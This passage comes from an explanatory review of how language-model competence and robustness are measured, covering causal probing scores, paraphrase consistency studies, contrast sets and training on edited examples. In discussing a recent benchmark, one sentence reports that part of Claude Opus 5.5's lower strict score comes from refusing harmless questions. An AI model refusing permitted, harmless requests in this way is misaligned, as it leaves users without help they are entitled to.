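A model whose answers *never* change has $c = 0$ and $e = 0$, so it scores $13/14$, or about 0.93. It distinguishes causal from environmental properties no better than the model that always changes, yet it scores well above BERT. The table adds a few more cases and shows what each would score if the two parts had equal weight, $(c + 1 - e)/2$.

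| How the model behaves | $c$ | $e$ | Score | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds only to the causal relation | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Never changes | 0% | 0% | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Changes half its words every time | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Changes 64% of its words every time | 64% | 64% | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Always changes | 100% | 100% | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Responds only to the other relations | 0% | 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

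BERT's average of 0.381 is what a model would get if every intervention replaced about 64% of its top words, regardless of the target. RoBERTa's 0.334 corresponds to about 69%. The averages therefore don't show that either model treats the causal relation differently from the rest.

The averages put limits on $e$ but not on $c$, which could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The causal relation contributes at most $1/14$ to the score, so BERT's average implies that interventions on irrelevant relations replaced between 59% and 67% of its top words. For RoBERTa the range is 64% to 72%. The gap between the two models could come entirely from a difference in $c$ or entirely from a difference in $e$.

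The score also depends on the step size $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, no answer changes and every model's score becomes 0.93. Scores are therefore comparable only at the same step size, and even then two models' scores may differ only because one model's state is easier to disturb.

This is a serious flaw in a test of the hypothesis. A model whose answers are hard to disturb would get a high competence score on the first task, and might also keep its answers when the second is reworded. The two measurements would then correlate even if the model used no causal property in either task. Equal weights would remove much of this problem, and reporting $c$ and $e$ separately would be even better.

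### Whether the intervention changes what it should

All of this assumes that an intervention changes the property it targets and nothing else. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, tested that assumption. They trained a separate set of probes, which took no part in the interventions, and used them to read the state before and after each one. *Completeness* measures how far the target property has moved to its intended value. *Selectivity* measures how little the reading of another property has moved. Both run from 0 to 1, and their harmonic mean is the intervention's *reliability*:

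$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}.$$

The harmonic mean is low if either part is low. An intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective but has a reliability near zero.

The task was to choose a verb, as in "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". The interventions switched the subject's grammatical number. The table compares the gradient step with AlterRep, a method that assumes the model stores the property in a simpler, linear form. Each figure is for the final layer, at the intervention strength that worked best.

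| Model | Gradient step | AlterRep |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.552 | 0.835 |
| GPT-2 | 0.958 | 0.427 |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 0.934 | 0.717 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 0.920 | 0.597 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 0.951 | 0.519 |

The gradient step did well in every model except BERT, and Davies and colleagues computed their scores at BERT's final layer. The best step size at that layer was 0.112, close to the 0.1 they used. Completeness was 0.89, but selectivity was only 0.40, so the step usually changed the subject's number and also disturbed the reading of the other noun.

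Poor selectivity matters a great deal to the competence score, because 13 of its 14 parts come from interventions on relations that should make no difference. If altering one of those relations also damages the causal one, a competent model will change its answer and lose credit. Canby and colleagues measured the reverse, how much altering the causal property damages an irrelevant one, on one grammatical task with two properties. Their figures can't correct the scores for the 14 relations, but they are a good reason to distrust those scores.

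The way Davies and colleagues trained their probes may make the problem worse. A probe trained to distinguish "device" from "fruit" could succeed by learning whether a word fits the blank, whatever the relation. All 14 probes might then detect much the same thing, and intervening on any relation would push the model away from its original answer. The experiment also sets the value for each of the 13 irrelevant relations to 0, which is how it already defines them. An ideal intervention would then change nothing, unless the model represents the relation anyway, but the gradient step still changes nearly all of the numbers.

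A changed answer could therefore mean that BERT relies on an irrelevant association, which is what Davies and colleagues meant to test, or only that the step damaged BERT's internal state. Random steps of the same size would help separate these explanations by serving as a control, as a plain paraphrase does for edits to text.

Davies and colleagues acknowledge that probes can rely on the wrong information and that interventions can damage information they don't target. They reply that researchers can calibrate the step by choosing the $\varepsilon$ that gives the balance of completeness and selectivity they need, or switch to a linear method that guarantees less damage. Calibration is an improvement, but Canby and colleagues found that every method they tested lost selectivity as it gained completeness.

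A good result on one model also may not hold for another. In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) applied the same gradient step to verb choice in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and its reliability was only 0.42. For other grammatical patterns in the same model, reliability ranged from 0.10 to 1.00. They point out that the boundary a probe learns between singular and plural may differ from the one the model uses to choose its next word.

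Their alternative uses no probe. It moves the state in whichever direction makes "are" more likely and "is" less likely, and reaches a reliability of 0.87 on verb choice in Llama 3. This is useful for steering a model but wouldn't measure its competence, because the method is designed to change the answer, so the change can't show which property the model was using.

### Drawing the graph

Computing the score also requires deciding in advance which properties determine the answer. The experiment used the simplest possible graph, which treats 13 of the 14 relations as irrelevant to each task, although the relations overlap. Davies and colleagues reply that the 13 together may still represent irrelevant associations in general.

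Overlap can distort the score badly, though. A model might sensibly use two of the other relations to work out a category and ignore the remaining 11. Both uses count as mistakes, so the model gets $12/14$, or 0.86, which is less than the 0.93 it would get for never responding to anything.

Some tasks have several correct graphs because there is more than one valid way to reach the answer. Davies and colleagues would compute the score for each graph and keep the highest. This is fair to models that use an unusual but sound method, though high scores become easier to get as the evaluator tries more graphs.

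For tasks whose structure is unknown, they suggest running the method in reverse. An algorithm would propose graphs, score the model against each, and stop at one that fits well. A person would still have to list the properties. The bigger difficulty is that this search finds the graph the *model* follows, which may be full of spurious associations. That graph can explain the model's behaviour, but measuring competence requires the graph of the task.

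### Copying a state from another sentence

The competence score adapts an older measure, *interchange intervention accuracy*, which changes the model's internal state by copying rather than by a gradient step. A researcher runs the model on two sentences and copies the part of the state that supposedly holds a property from one run into the other. For example, if the researcher copies grammatical number from "the gorilla ___ a primate" into the state for "orangutans ___ primates", a model that uses grammatical number should switch from "are" to "is".

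Huang and colleagues, who used such swaps to predict whether a model's answers would be right, write the operation as

$$r_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^\top Q)\, r_{\text{base}} + Q^\top Q\, r_{\text{source}}.$$

The matrix $Q$ selects the directions in the state that hold the property. Along those directions the new state comes from the source sentence, and everything else comes from the base sentence. A training procedure finds the $Q$ that works best. The measure is then the share of pairs for which the model gives the answer that the graph predicts:

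$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{answer after the swap}_i = \text{answer the graph predicts}_i\big].$$

Copying has advantages over a gradient step. The inserted values come from a real sentence, so the model is less likely to end up in a state that no text would produce. The graph also predicts a particular answer, "is", whereas the competence score accepts anything but "are". If the answer follows the copied number across many pairs of sentences, the other differences between the sentences can't matter much. But if the two sentences have the same grammatical number in half the pairs, the baseline is 50%, because a model that chooses verbs correctly but doesn't respond to the swap will get those pairs right.

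Davies and colleagues wanted to predict behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, so they preferred the gradient step, which can set properties to combinations that appear in no available sentence. They concede that this leaves more room for error, because the requested combination may not correspond to any state.

Interchange interventions can also mislead if the researcher may search too freely for the property. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, replacing the linear $Q$ with an arbitrarily flexible function makes *any* network match *any* algorithm perfectly. In their experiments, language models with random, untrained weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on sentences like "Ann and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a book to ___", where the answer is "Ann". These models can't do the task,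 so the flexible function must have supplied the algorithm.

Keeping the function linear avoids this result but misses any property that the model stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how much flexibility to allow. Their theorem doesn't apply directly to the competence score, but the probes used to compute that score are also nonlinear, which Davies and colleagues consider an advantage. An untrained model would be a good control for either measure, because if it appears competent, the measure is detecting something other than competence.

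### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published competence scores for models newer than BERT and RoBERTa. Later work applied the interventions and the tests of their reliability to models of up to 8 billion parameters, but did not compute the score. Davies and colleagues expected the method to scale to much larger models and planned to try it. For BERT and RoBERTa, a full run of all 14 tasks took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card. But the method needs access to a model's internal state, so outside evaluators can use it only on models with downloadable weights.

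## Paraphrase studies: does accuracy predict consistency on the same task?

Accuracy is much easier to measure than competence. If it already predicts which models give the same answer when someone rewords the question, a separate competence score adds little.

In a 2021 study by Elazar and colleagues, accuracy and consistency were correlated across factual relations, with correlations ranging from 0.67 for the smaller version of RoBERTa to 0.82 for the larger version of BERT. The larger BERT was 92% consistent about which city is a country's capital but only 44% consistent about who owns what. But a small RoBERTa trained on 1 million tokens (words or pieces of words) was less accurate than larger ones trained on 10 million and 100 million, yet more consistent, at 37% compared with 30% and 32%.

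### A correlation across easy and hard tests

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim that accuracy predicts consistency, in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They gave nine models 100 items from each of six tests. The easiest was IMDB, where the model judges whether a film review is positive, and the hardest was GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every item in 24 configurations, and an item counted as consistent only if all 24 answers matched. In a linear fit, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency. The researchers conclude that robustness mostly develops on its own once a model masters a task, so measuring it separately may deserve less effort.

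However, about 87% of the variance in their published accuracies is between tests, and only 13% is between models on the same test. Average accuracy was 97% on IMDB and 45% on GPQA, while all nine models scored between 95% and 97% on IMDB. The 92.4% therefore mainly reflects that models are more consistent on easy tests than on hard ones. It could be nearly as high even if accuracy were a poor guide to which of two models is more consistent on a given test.

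Accuracy can be a poor guide to consistency. On BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions about a passage, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b differ by one point in accuracy, but the larger model is 78% consistent and the smaller one 56%. On MMLU, the broad test of school and university subjects, they differ by 6 points in accuracy and 40 in consistency.

The 24 configurations also differ in more than wording. They combine two prompt templates, two numbers of worked examples (two or four), three noise conditions and two temperatures. The noise conditions were no noise, every space swapped for another character such as a tab, and 70 random characters added at each end of the prompt. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word, and at both settings used (0.2 and 0.6) a model can give different answers to the same prompt. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in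 Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10% to 34% of the variation in models' outputs to this kind of randomness. The models in that test were generating creative ideas, and the share is probably lower for yes/no questions, but some of the inconsistency that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues measured has nothing to do with wording. They reworded only the template, so the questions inside it apparently kept their wording.

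As further support, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues cite ToRR, an earlier benchmark of questions about tables. Its robustness score is 1 minus the average gap between a model's best and worst results on an item, so a model gets full marks for an item it fails every time. In the published scores of 14 models, accuracy and robustness have a correlation of 0.98 on an easy set of questions about Wikipedia tables, but −0.11 on FinQA, a harder set about financial reports. Most of this difference is due to Llama 3.1 8B, which was only 4% accurate on FinQA but had the highest robustness score of the 14, at 63%. Without it, the FinQA correlation is about 0.6.

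### How tightly accuracy limits robustness

Some connection between accuracy and robustness is pure arithmetic. Suppose a model answers every item in $k$ versions, and a share $p$ of all its answers is right. Its strict accuracy, the share of items it answers correctly in every version, then satisfies

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - k(1-p)\big) \;\leq\; \text{strict accuracy} \;\leq\; p.$$

The upper limit holds because an item that is right in every version contributes fully to $p$, so such items can't make up more than a share $p$ of the test. The lower limit comes from spreading out the errors. The model makes $k(1-p)$ errors per item on average, and one error is enough to spoil an item, so the errors spoil the most items when each falls on a different one.

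With 24 versions and 97% accuracy, the limits are 28% and 97%. On a test of 100 items, the model gives 2,400 answers and gets 72 wrong, and its strict accuracy depends on where those 72 errors fall:

| How the errors are spread | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|
| 3 items wrong in all 24 versions | 97% |
| 6 items wrong in 12 versions each | 94% |
| Every answer has the same independent 3% chance of being wrong | about 48% |
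| 72 items wrong in one version each | 28% |

With accuracy below about 96%, the share of questions a model answers correctly in all 24 versions could be as low as zero. The upper limit is higher for consistency than for this share, because a model that repeats the same wrong answer in every version is also consistent. A model with 97% accuracy could be anywhere from 28% to 100% consistent.

The third row of the table is Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' baseline, $p^{24}$, which is how often all 24 answers would be right if each were independently right with probability $p$. Models beat this baseline by 43 points on average on IMDB and by 63 on BoolQ. The researchers take this as evidence that high accuracy brings more robustness than chance would.

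But almost any model would beat $p^k$, because the baseline assumes that all items are equally hard. Let $q_i$ be the chance that the model answers item $i$ correctly in any one version. Even if the versions are independent of each other, expected strict accuracy over $n$ items is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^k \;\geq\; \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\Big)^k = p^k,$$

and the two sides are equal only if every $q_i$ is the same. A model that knows 94 answers and tosses a coin on the other six would be 97% accurate, with a strict accuracy of 94%, nearly twice the baseline. Its answers to those six questions would still be random. So beating the baseline shows that errors cluster on certain items, which is true of nearly every test that has easy and hard questions. It isn't evidence that the model copes well with rewording.

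The same arithmetic applies to the two gpt-oss models, which were equally accurate but differed greatly in consistency because the smaller model's errors were spread over twice as many questions. At 94% accuracy, each model got about 144 of its 2,400 answers wrong. The smaller model changed its answer on 44 questions, so it averaged at most 3.3 errors on each of them. The larger model changed its answer on 22, so it averaged at most 6.5.

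### Comparing models on the same test

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) took about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks and had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each. They then gave the original questions and the paraphrases to 34 models. On average, a model chose the same option for all six versions of 70% to 85% of questions, depending on the benchmark. The correlation between accuracy and consistency was 0.79 for models with more than 15 billion parameters. For smaller models it was −0.51, so the less accurate of these tended to be more consistent.

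Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models repeat one answer whatever the wording, but they say this doesn't explain why the most consistent models are also the least accurate. The accuracies in their table suggest that some models always choose the same option number. Six of the smaller models score within a point of each other on all six benchmarks (about 22% on the first, 25% on the second and 23% on the third), which would otherwise be an odd coincidence. Like the program that always answers "animal", a model that always picks option 1 is perfectly consistent, but with four options it is right only about a quarter of the time. These six models probably explain much of the negative correlation.

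The correlation of 0.79 for larger models is more encouraging, but, like the 92.4% figure, it pools benchmarks of different difficulty. It also accounts for only 62% of the variance.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) provide enough data in *Same Question, Different Answers* to compare models on one test at a time. They tested 13 models on questions with free-form answers and had the models always choose the most probable next word, which removes sampling randomness. They labelled answers to factual questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The table shows the correlation across the 13 models, calculated from their published figures, between accuracy in the original wording and the share of questions on which the label never changed.

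| Test | Range of accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 63% to 95% | 0.98 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 30% to 96% | 0.85 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 17% to 76% | 0.83 |
| SimpleQA (obscure factual questions) | 0% to 38% | −0.11 |

On the first three tests, accuracy predicts very well which models are more consistent. This result supports Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' claim better than their own 92.4% does, because it compares models on the same questions. The relationship is partly arithmetic, since a model with few errors has few questions on which its answers can vary. Nine of the 13 models also come from two families, Qwen and Llama, so they are not 13 independent data points.

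On SimpleQA the relationship disappears. Llama 3.1 8B was right about 1% of the time, and its label never changed on 96% of the questions, because it nearly always declined to answer. GPT-4.1 was right 38% of the time, and its label never changed on 70% of the questions. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case with clinical questions. Among the small models tested, Gemma 2 was the most consistent on every dataset but also the least accurate, at 33% to 44%. Llama 3.2 was the most accurate on most datasets, at up to 65%.

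Accuracy therefore seems to predict consistency among models that are reasonably good at a test, but hardly at all among models that mostly fail it. This is likely because rewording a question shifts the probability of each possible answer, but changes the model's choice only if the shift is larger than the top answer's lead over the second. A model that is good at a test probably gives most right answers a large lead. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* links such shifts to how far apart models place prompts with the same meaning. Forcing the distance between two such prompts to zero at one layer made the outputs less sensitive to wording.

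If this explanation is right, a model can be consistent even when wording affects it. Its answers would stay the same because the right answer's lead over the alternatives is larger than the effect of an environmental property, not because the model relies only on causal properties. The model would also be less consistent on harder questions, where the lead is smaller.

Better models tend to be more accurate and more consistent on many tasks, so a competence score on one task could predict robustness on another simply because it tracks accuracy. The score would be useful only if it also predicted differences in robustness between models with similar accuracy, such as the two gpt-oss models on BoolQ.

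### Stable averages and unstable answers

A model's average accuracy usually changes little when someone rewords a test. Faghih and colleagues found that it typically moved by 0 to 5 points, but individual answers were much less stable. For up to 23% of questions, the label for the original wording differed from the most common label across all wordings. For up to 47%, at least two wordings produced different labels.

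Average accuracy stays stable because rewording makes a model lose some right answers and gain about as many on other questions. On TruthfulQA, the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 scored 16.9% both with the original wording and when the researchers took its most common label across wordings, yet these two labels differed on 23% of the questions. The changes did not cancel for the small program in the first section that relied on grammatical number, because the rewrite reversed its cue on every item.

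Some of these changes don't affect whether an answer is right. The smallest Qwen 3 model got nothing right on SimpleQA in any wording, but its label still changed on 9% of the questions because it switched between wrong answers and no answer. This is less of an issue on the maths tests, where labels also often change. GPT-4.1 solved 94% of the GSM8K problems in their original wording, but its label changed between wordings on 15% of the problems.

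Faghih and colleagues also compare strict accuracy with the share of questions that a model answers correctly in *at least one* wording. Ordinary accuracy lies between these two measures, which differed most for models of middling ability. Some models could answer an additional 30% of the questions when the wording suited them. The researchers call this latent knowledge. Part of it is probably luck, since a model that guesses has more chances to be right when it sees more wordings, but obscure facts and numerical answers are hard to guess.

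Whether a phrasing helps or hurts usually depends on the example, so there is rarely a single bad wording to avoid. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) split the variation in models' results on individual examples into its sources. On average, 54% came from the combination of phrasing and example, and on two of the tasks the share was above 70%. Few phrasings were best or worst throughout, and averaging over a test hides how a phrasing's effect varies between examples.

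This is also why model rankings can stay stable when questions are reworded, even though individual answers change. Lunardi and colleagues found that ranking models by accuracy gave nearly the same order on the original questions and the paraphrases for all six benchmarks (a rank correlation above 0.9). Most models scored lower on the paraphrases, though. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 did clearly worse and one did better. One possible reason is that the original questions were in the models' training text, so the models had partly memorized them. The drop was somewhat more common on older benchmarks, as we would expect if the models had memorized the questions, but with only six benchmarks the trend isn't statistically significant.

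Larger models are not always more stable. Sadrieh's review of earlier work describes a study by Cao and colleagues in which the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 performed better on average than the 7-billion-parameter version, but its performance varied slightly more across prompts. The larger model scored 45 points higher with its best prompt than with its worst. But in the Qwen 3 family, Faghih and colleagues found that larger models were both more accurate and more consistent, and that letting a model reason at length before answering improved both. Lunardi and colleagues had found that written-out reasoning reduced consistency by about 7%. The difference may be because they tested older models, many of which had trouble producing such reasoning at all.

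### Bad paraphrases and rigid scoring

A changed answer is a failure only if the paraphrase kept the meaning and the scorer read both answers correctly. Researchers disagree about how often either condition is not met.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and the answer format but not the question. They scored most answers in two ways. A rigid automatic method compared the probabilities of the answer options or searched for text in an expected format, and another language model judged whether each answer matched the correct one.

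The results depended heavily on the scoring method. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a language model as the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Rankings of four models also became more stable, with the average rank correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On a maths benchmark, where the automatic scorer could recognise equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similar results, so the problem is poor answer matching rather than automatic scoring in general.

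This criticism may apply to some of the evidence above. Lunardi and colleagues told models to reply with a number only and took the most probable next token as the answer, so a model that could answer correctly but tended to start with a word would have scored badly. This method may partly explain why six models seem to choose the same option every time. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues required an exact match between answers, apart from capitals and spacing.

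However, the same study contains evidence that the sensitivity is real. Hua and colleagues had people grade one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The answers were all right or all wrong on 73% of the questions and mixed on the other 27%. The share of stable questions was 88% on SimpleQA but only 52% on GPQA. The researchers present the 73% as high agreement, and it supports their point about averages, but a model that changes between right and wrong on 27% of questions is not robust in the sense that matters for the cross-task hypothesis.

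Paraphrases can also change the meaning of the original. Graduate students checked a sample of Elazar and colleagues' paraphrases and agreed that 95.5% were genuine. Faghih and colleagues generated theirs with GPT-4.1 mini and discarded any that were too close to the original wording. They then asked a language model whether both versions requested the same information, and checked that each version implied the other. People who reviewed about 1,250 of the remaining pairs agreed that 92% to 98% asked the same thing, depending on the dataset.

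Even at those rates, errors add up when a question has several paraphrases. If 5% of paraphrases change the meaning, independently of each other, then $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%, of questions with five paraphrases will have at least one bad one. That is similar to the share of questions on which the models Lunardi and colleagues tested gave more than one answer (15% to 30%). The 23% is an upper estimate of the apparent inconsistency that bad paraphrases would cause, because not every bad paraphrase would change a model's choice among four options. Still, a small rate of bad paraphrases can produce a large rate of apparent inconsistency, especially under measures that require every answer to match.

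Lunardi and colleagues left manual checks of the paraphrases to future work and instead offered indirect evidence that the paraphrases kept the questions' meaning. Models gave more distinct answers as the researchers added paraphrases, and average accuracy was 54% on both the first and the last paraphrase of each question. Paraphrases that damaged the meaning at random would produce both patterns, so neither result rules them out.

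The risk is greatest when researchers choose items because models fail on them. *RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) is a benchmark of questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered with full reliability in only one or two of three wordings. Questions with a faulty paraphrase are more likely than most to meet that condition, so this selection raises the share of any such questions in the benchmark. It also makes Llama 3.1 8B look worse than the other models, because the questions were chosen because its answers to them were inconsistent. On the maths questions, Llama was 74% accurate but less consistent than a Mistral model that was 34% accurate.

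### Training that changes one without the other

Training experiments complement correlations by showing whether a change in accuracy brings a change in consistency. Elazar and colleagues trained the smaller BERT to give matching answers to different phrasings. When they left out continued practice at filling in blanks, the model's consistency rose from 58% to 81%, but its accuracy fell from 46% to 17%.

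Choi fine-tuned three small models to restate a question, paraphrase it and check that the answer stayed the same. On general knowledge, all three became more accurate and more consistent. On maths the results were mixed:

| Model | Accuracy before and after | Consistency score before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8%, 68.5% | 1.92, 2.32 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.4%, 40.5% | 2.73, 2.62 |
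| Qwen 3 4B | 94.2%, 95.1% | 4.49, 4.86 |

(The score rises by 1 when the typical variation in accuracy between wordings halves.) Llama became more consistent and less accurate, while Mistral did the opposite. Llama's gain calls for some caution because Choi selected the questions for the original Llama's inconsistency on them, so almost any change to the model would tend to make it look more consistent on them.

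Sadrieh studied why ordinary training on several phrasings improves robustness so little. Each phrasing of an example pushes the model's parameters in a slightly different direction, and for 57% of the parameters, at least two phrasings pushed in opposite directions. Two methods that resolve these conflicts nearly halved the variation on individual examples in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy. Other methods that train on varied phrasings raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variation.

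Accuracy and consistency probably rise together across existing models because size and better training improve both. So the high correlations on GSM8K and similar tests don't mean that raising accuracy will by itself make a model consistent.

### How reliable current models are

Most of the models above are at least one generation old. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as requests to count the mugs in a picture or reverse a string of letters. The prompts come in families of four, with variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change a picture's layout but keep the task and its difficulty the same. Some variants have a different correct answer, so not all of them preserve the original meaning.

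The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their average score was 85.8% when a family counted as correct only if the model answered all four of its prompts correctly on all four tries. In the table, the limit is the lowest score possible for a given single-try accuracy $p$ with 16 answers per family, and the baseline is $p^{16}$.

| Model | Single try | Limit | Baseline | All 16 answers right |
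|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 65% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 30% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 0% | 23% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0% | 0.2% | 18.6% |

Single-try accuracy ranks the 18 models almost exactly as the stricter score does, with only two pairs of neighbours swapped. Some agreement is expected, because the stricter score requires every answer to be right and so includes accuracy. Accuracy predicts the size of the differences between models less well. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter score. About 4 of those points come from Opus refusing harmless questions.

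These figures probably make current models look less reliable than they are in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts on which at least one of several earlier models had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On text-only families, the top nine models scored between 83% and 97%. Rewording also accounts for only part of the shortfall. On average, about half of it came from prompts that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others, with identical input. It is also unclear how well people would do, because the human testers tried only the original prompt in each family, once each. They got 90.8% of the final set right.

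Faulty items were a problem here too. After an audit, the researchers removed 115 of the 251 families that people found easy, because they had ambiguous prompts, wrong reference answers or variants that changed the task. If nearly half of the families in a carefully built set had such faults, benchmarks with no manual check may have many more than their creators realise.

When one of the 12 best models made any error in a family that survived the audit, it usually answered three of the four prompts correctly on every try and failed only on the remaining one. Gemini 4 Carbon's errors clustered strongly on particular prompts. It was right on all four tries at the same prompt 93.8% of the time, compared with 84% if its errors had been independent. Its errors hardly clustered within families. It passed 80.5% of the families, compared with 77.4% if failures on the four prompts had been unrelated.

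Different models often failed on the same prompt. In one family of spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models made errors on the same variant. Models answered that variant incorrectly in 78 of 108 attempts, compared with 11 of 324 attempts for the other three prompts combined.

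## Contrast sets: does the model change its answer when the meaning changes?

Paraphrase studies alone can't show that a model is competent, because the program that always answers "animal" would pass them all. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) describes the same problem for free-form answers, where a model that always produced generic, template-like text would look perfectly stable. A test of competence also needs edits that change the correct answer.

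### Stability and sensitivity

Call the share of meaning-preserving rewrites that leave a model's answer unchanged its *stability*, and the share of meaning-altering edits that change its answer its *sensitivity*. In the test of animals and tools, a rewrite could switch a noun between singular and plural. An edit could replace an animal with a tool, or a tool with an animal, and keep the grammatical number. Four programs then produce four different patterns:

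| How the program answers | Stability | Sensitivity | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| By what the noun refers to | 100% | 100% | The causal property |
| Always "animal" | 100% | 0% | Nothing in the input |
| "Animal" if plural, "tool" if singular | 0% | 0% | An environmental property |
| "Animal" for plural animals and singular tools, otherwise "tool" | 0% | 100% | Both properties |

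The bottom program uses the right property but also one it should ignore, so high sensitivity is no better evidence of competence than high stability. Neither score measures whether the answers are correct, so the program with the swapped names gets 100% on both.

High scores on both are also convincing only if the rewrites and edits are well chosen. Suppose the rewrites only put "the" before each noun, and the edits replaced plural animals with singular tools and vice versa ("orangutans" with "a hammer"). The program that relies on grammatical number would score 100% on both. To catch a shortcut, a rewrite has to change the cue the shortcut uses, or a meaning-altering edit has to leave that cue unchanged.

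### Contrast sets

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed that the creators of a test edit some of its items by hand. The edits should be small enough to preserve any surface pattern in the original, but most should change the correct answer. An item and its edited versions form a *contrast set*. The editors work without seeing a model's answers, so that they don't merely collect one model's mistakes.

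One task in the contrast sets is to work out the structure of a sentence. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" belongs to "talks". An editor changed the ending to "with great urgency", which belongs to "demanded". A model that decides from only the words "demanded talks with" will treat both sentences alike and get one of them wrong.

*Contrast consistency* is the share of sets in which a model gets every item right, including the original. It is strict accuracy with meaning-altering edits in place of rewrites. Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten existing tests and tried one strong model of the time on each, usually BERT or a relative of it:

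| Test | Original items | Edited items | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 (is a sentence true of two photographs?) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES (order of events) | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English (sentence structure) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM (arguments for or against a claim) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP (arithmetic about a passage) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
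| Quoref (who or what a phrase refers to) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES (applying a cause and effect to a new case) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

(All figures are percentages. DROP and Quoref give partial credit in the first two columns.)

Every model did worse on the edited items, by 5 to 26 points. The low consistency scores are less informative than they look, because a single error spoils a set. In *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, Johnson and Marasović (2023) therefore compare a model's consistency with what its accuracy would produce by chance. If a test has $n$ pairs of items and a model gets $a$ of the $2n$ items right, the chance that it gets both items right in exactly $c$ pairs is

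$$\Pr(c \mid a) = \binom{n}{c}\binom{n-c}{a-2c}\,2^{a-2c} \Big/ \binom{2n}{a}.$$

The numerator counts the ways to choose the $c$ pairs with both answers right, the pairs that supply the other $a-2c$ right answers, and the item that is right in each of those other pairs. A model's *relative consistency* is the probability that a random arrangement of its right answers is no more consistent than the actual one. It was 98% for PERSPECTRUM and ROPES and 95% for MC-TACO, but almost zero for sentence structure.

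Like the baseline $p^k$ for paraphrases, this calculation assumes that all items are equally hard. Varying difficulty would raise the values, so the high ones are not very impressive, but the near-zero one is strong evidence. If the model's errors on original and edited sentences had been independent, it would have got both right in about 30% of pairs ($0.647 \times 0.460$), but it got both right in only 17.3%. A model that never changes its answer gets exactly one sentence right in each pair, and Gardner and colleagues conclude that this model almost never used the content of the phrase to decide.

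They also warn that contrast sets can only reveal failures. Nobody can write every possible edit to an item, so a perfect score doesn't confirm that a model follows the task's definition.

### Training on edited examples

If edits can reveal shortcuts, training on them might remove the shortcuts. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to reverse the verdict of film reviews while keeping them coherent and changing nothing unnecessary. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Researchers call the combination of original and edited examples *counterfactually augmented data*. The table shows accuracy on original reviews, followed by accuracy on edited ones:

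| Training reviews | Model that counts words | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0%, 51.0% | 87.4%, 82.2% |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3%, 91.2% | 80.4%, 90.8% |
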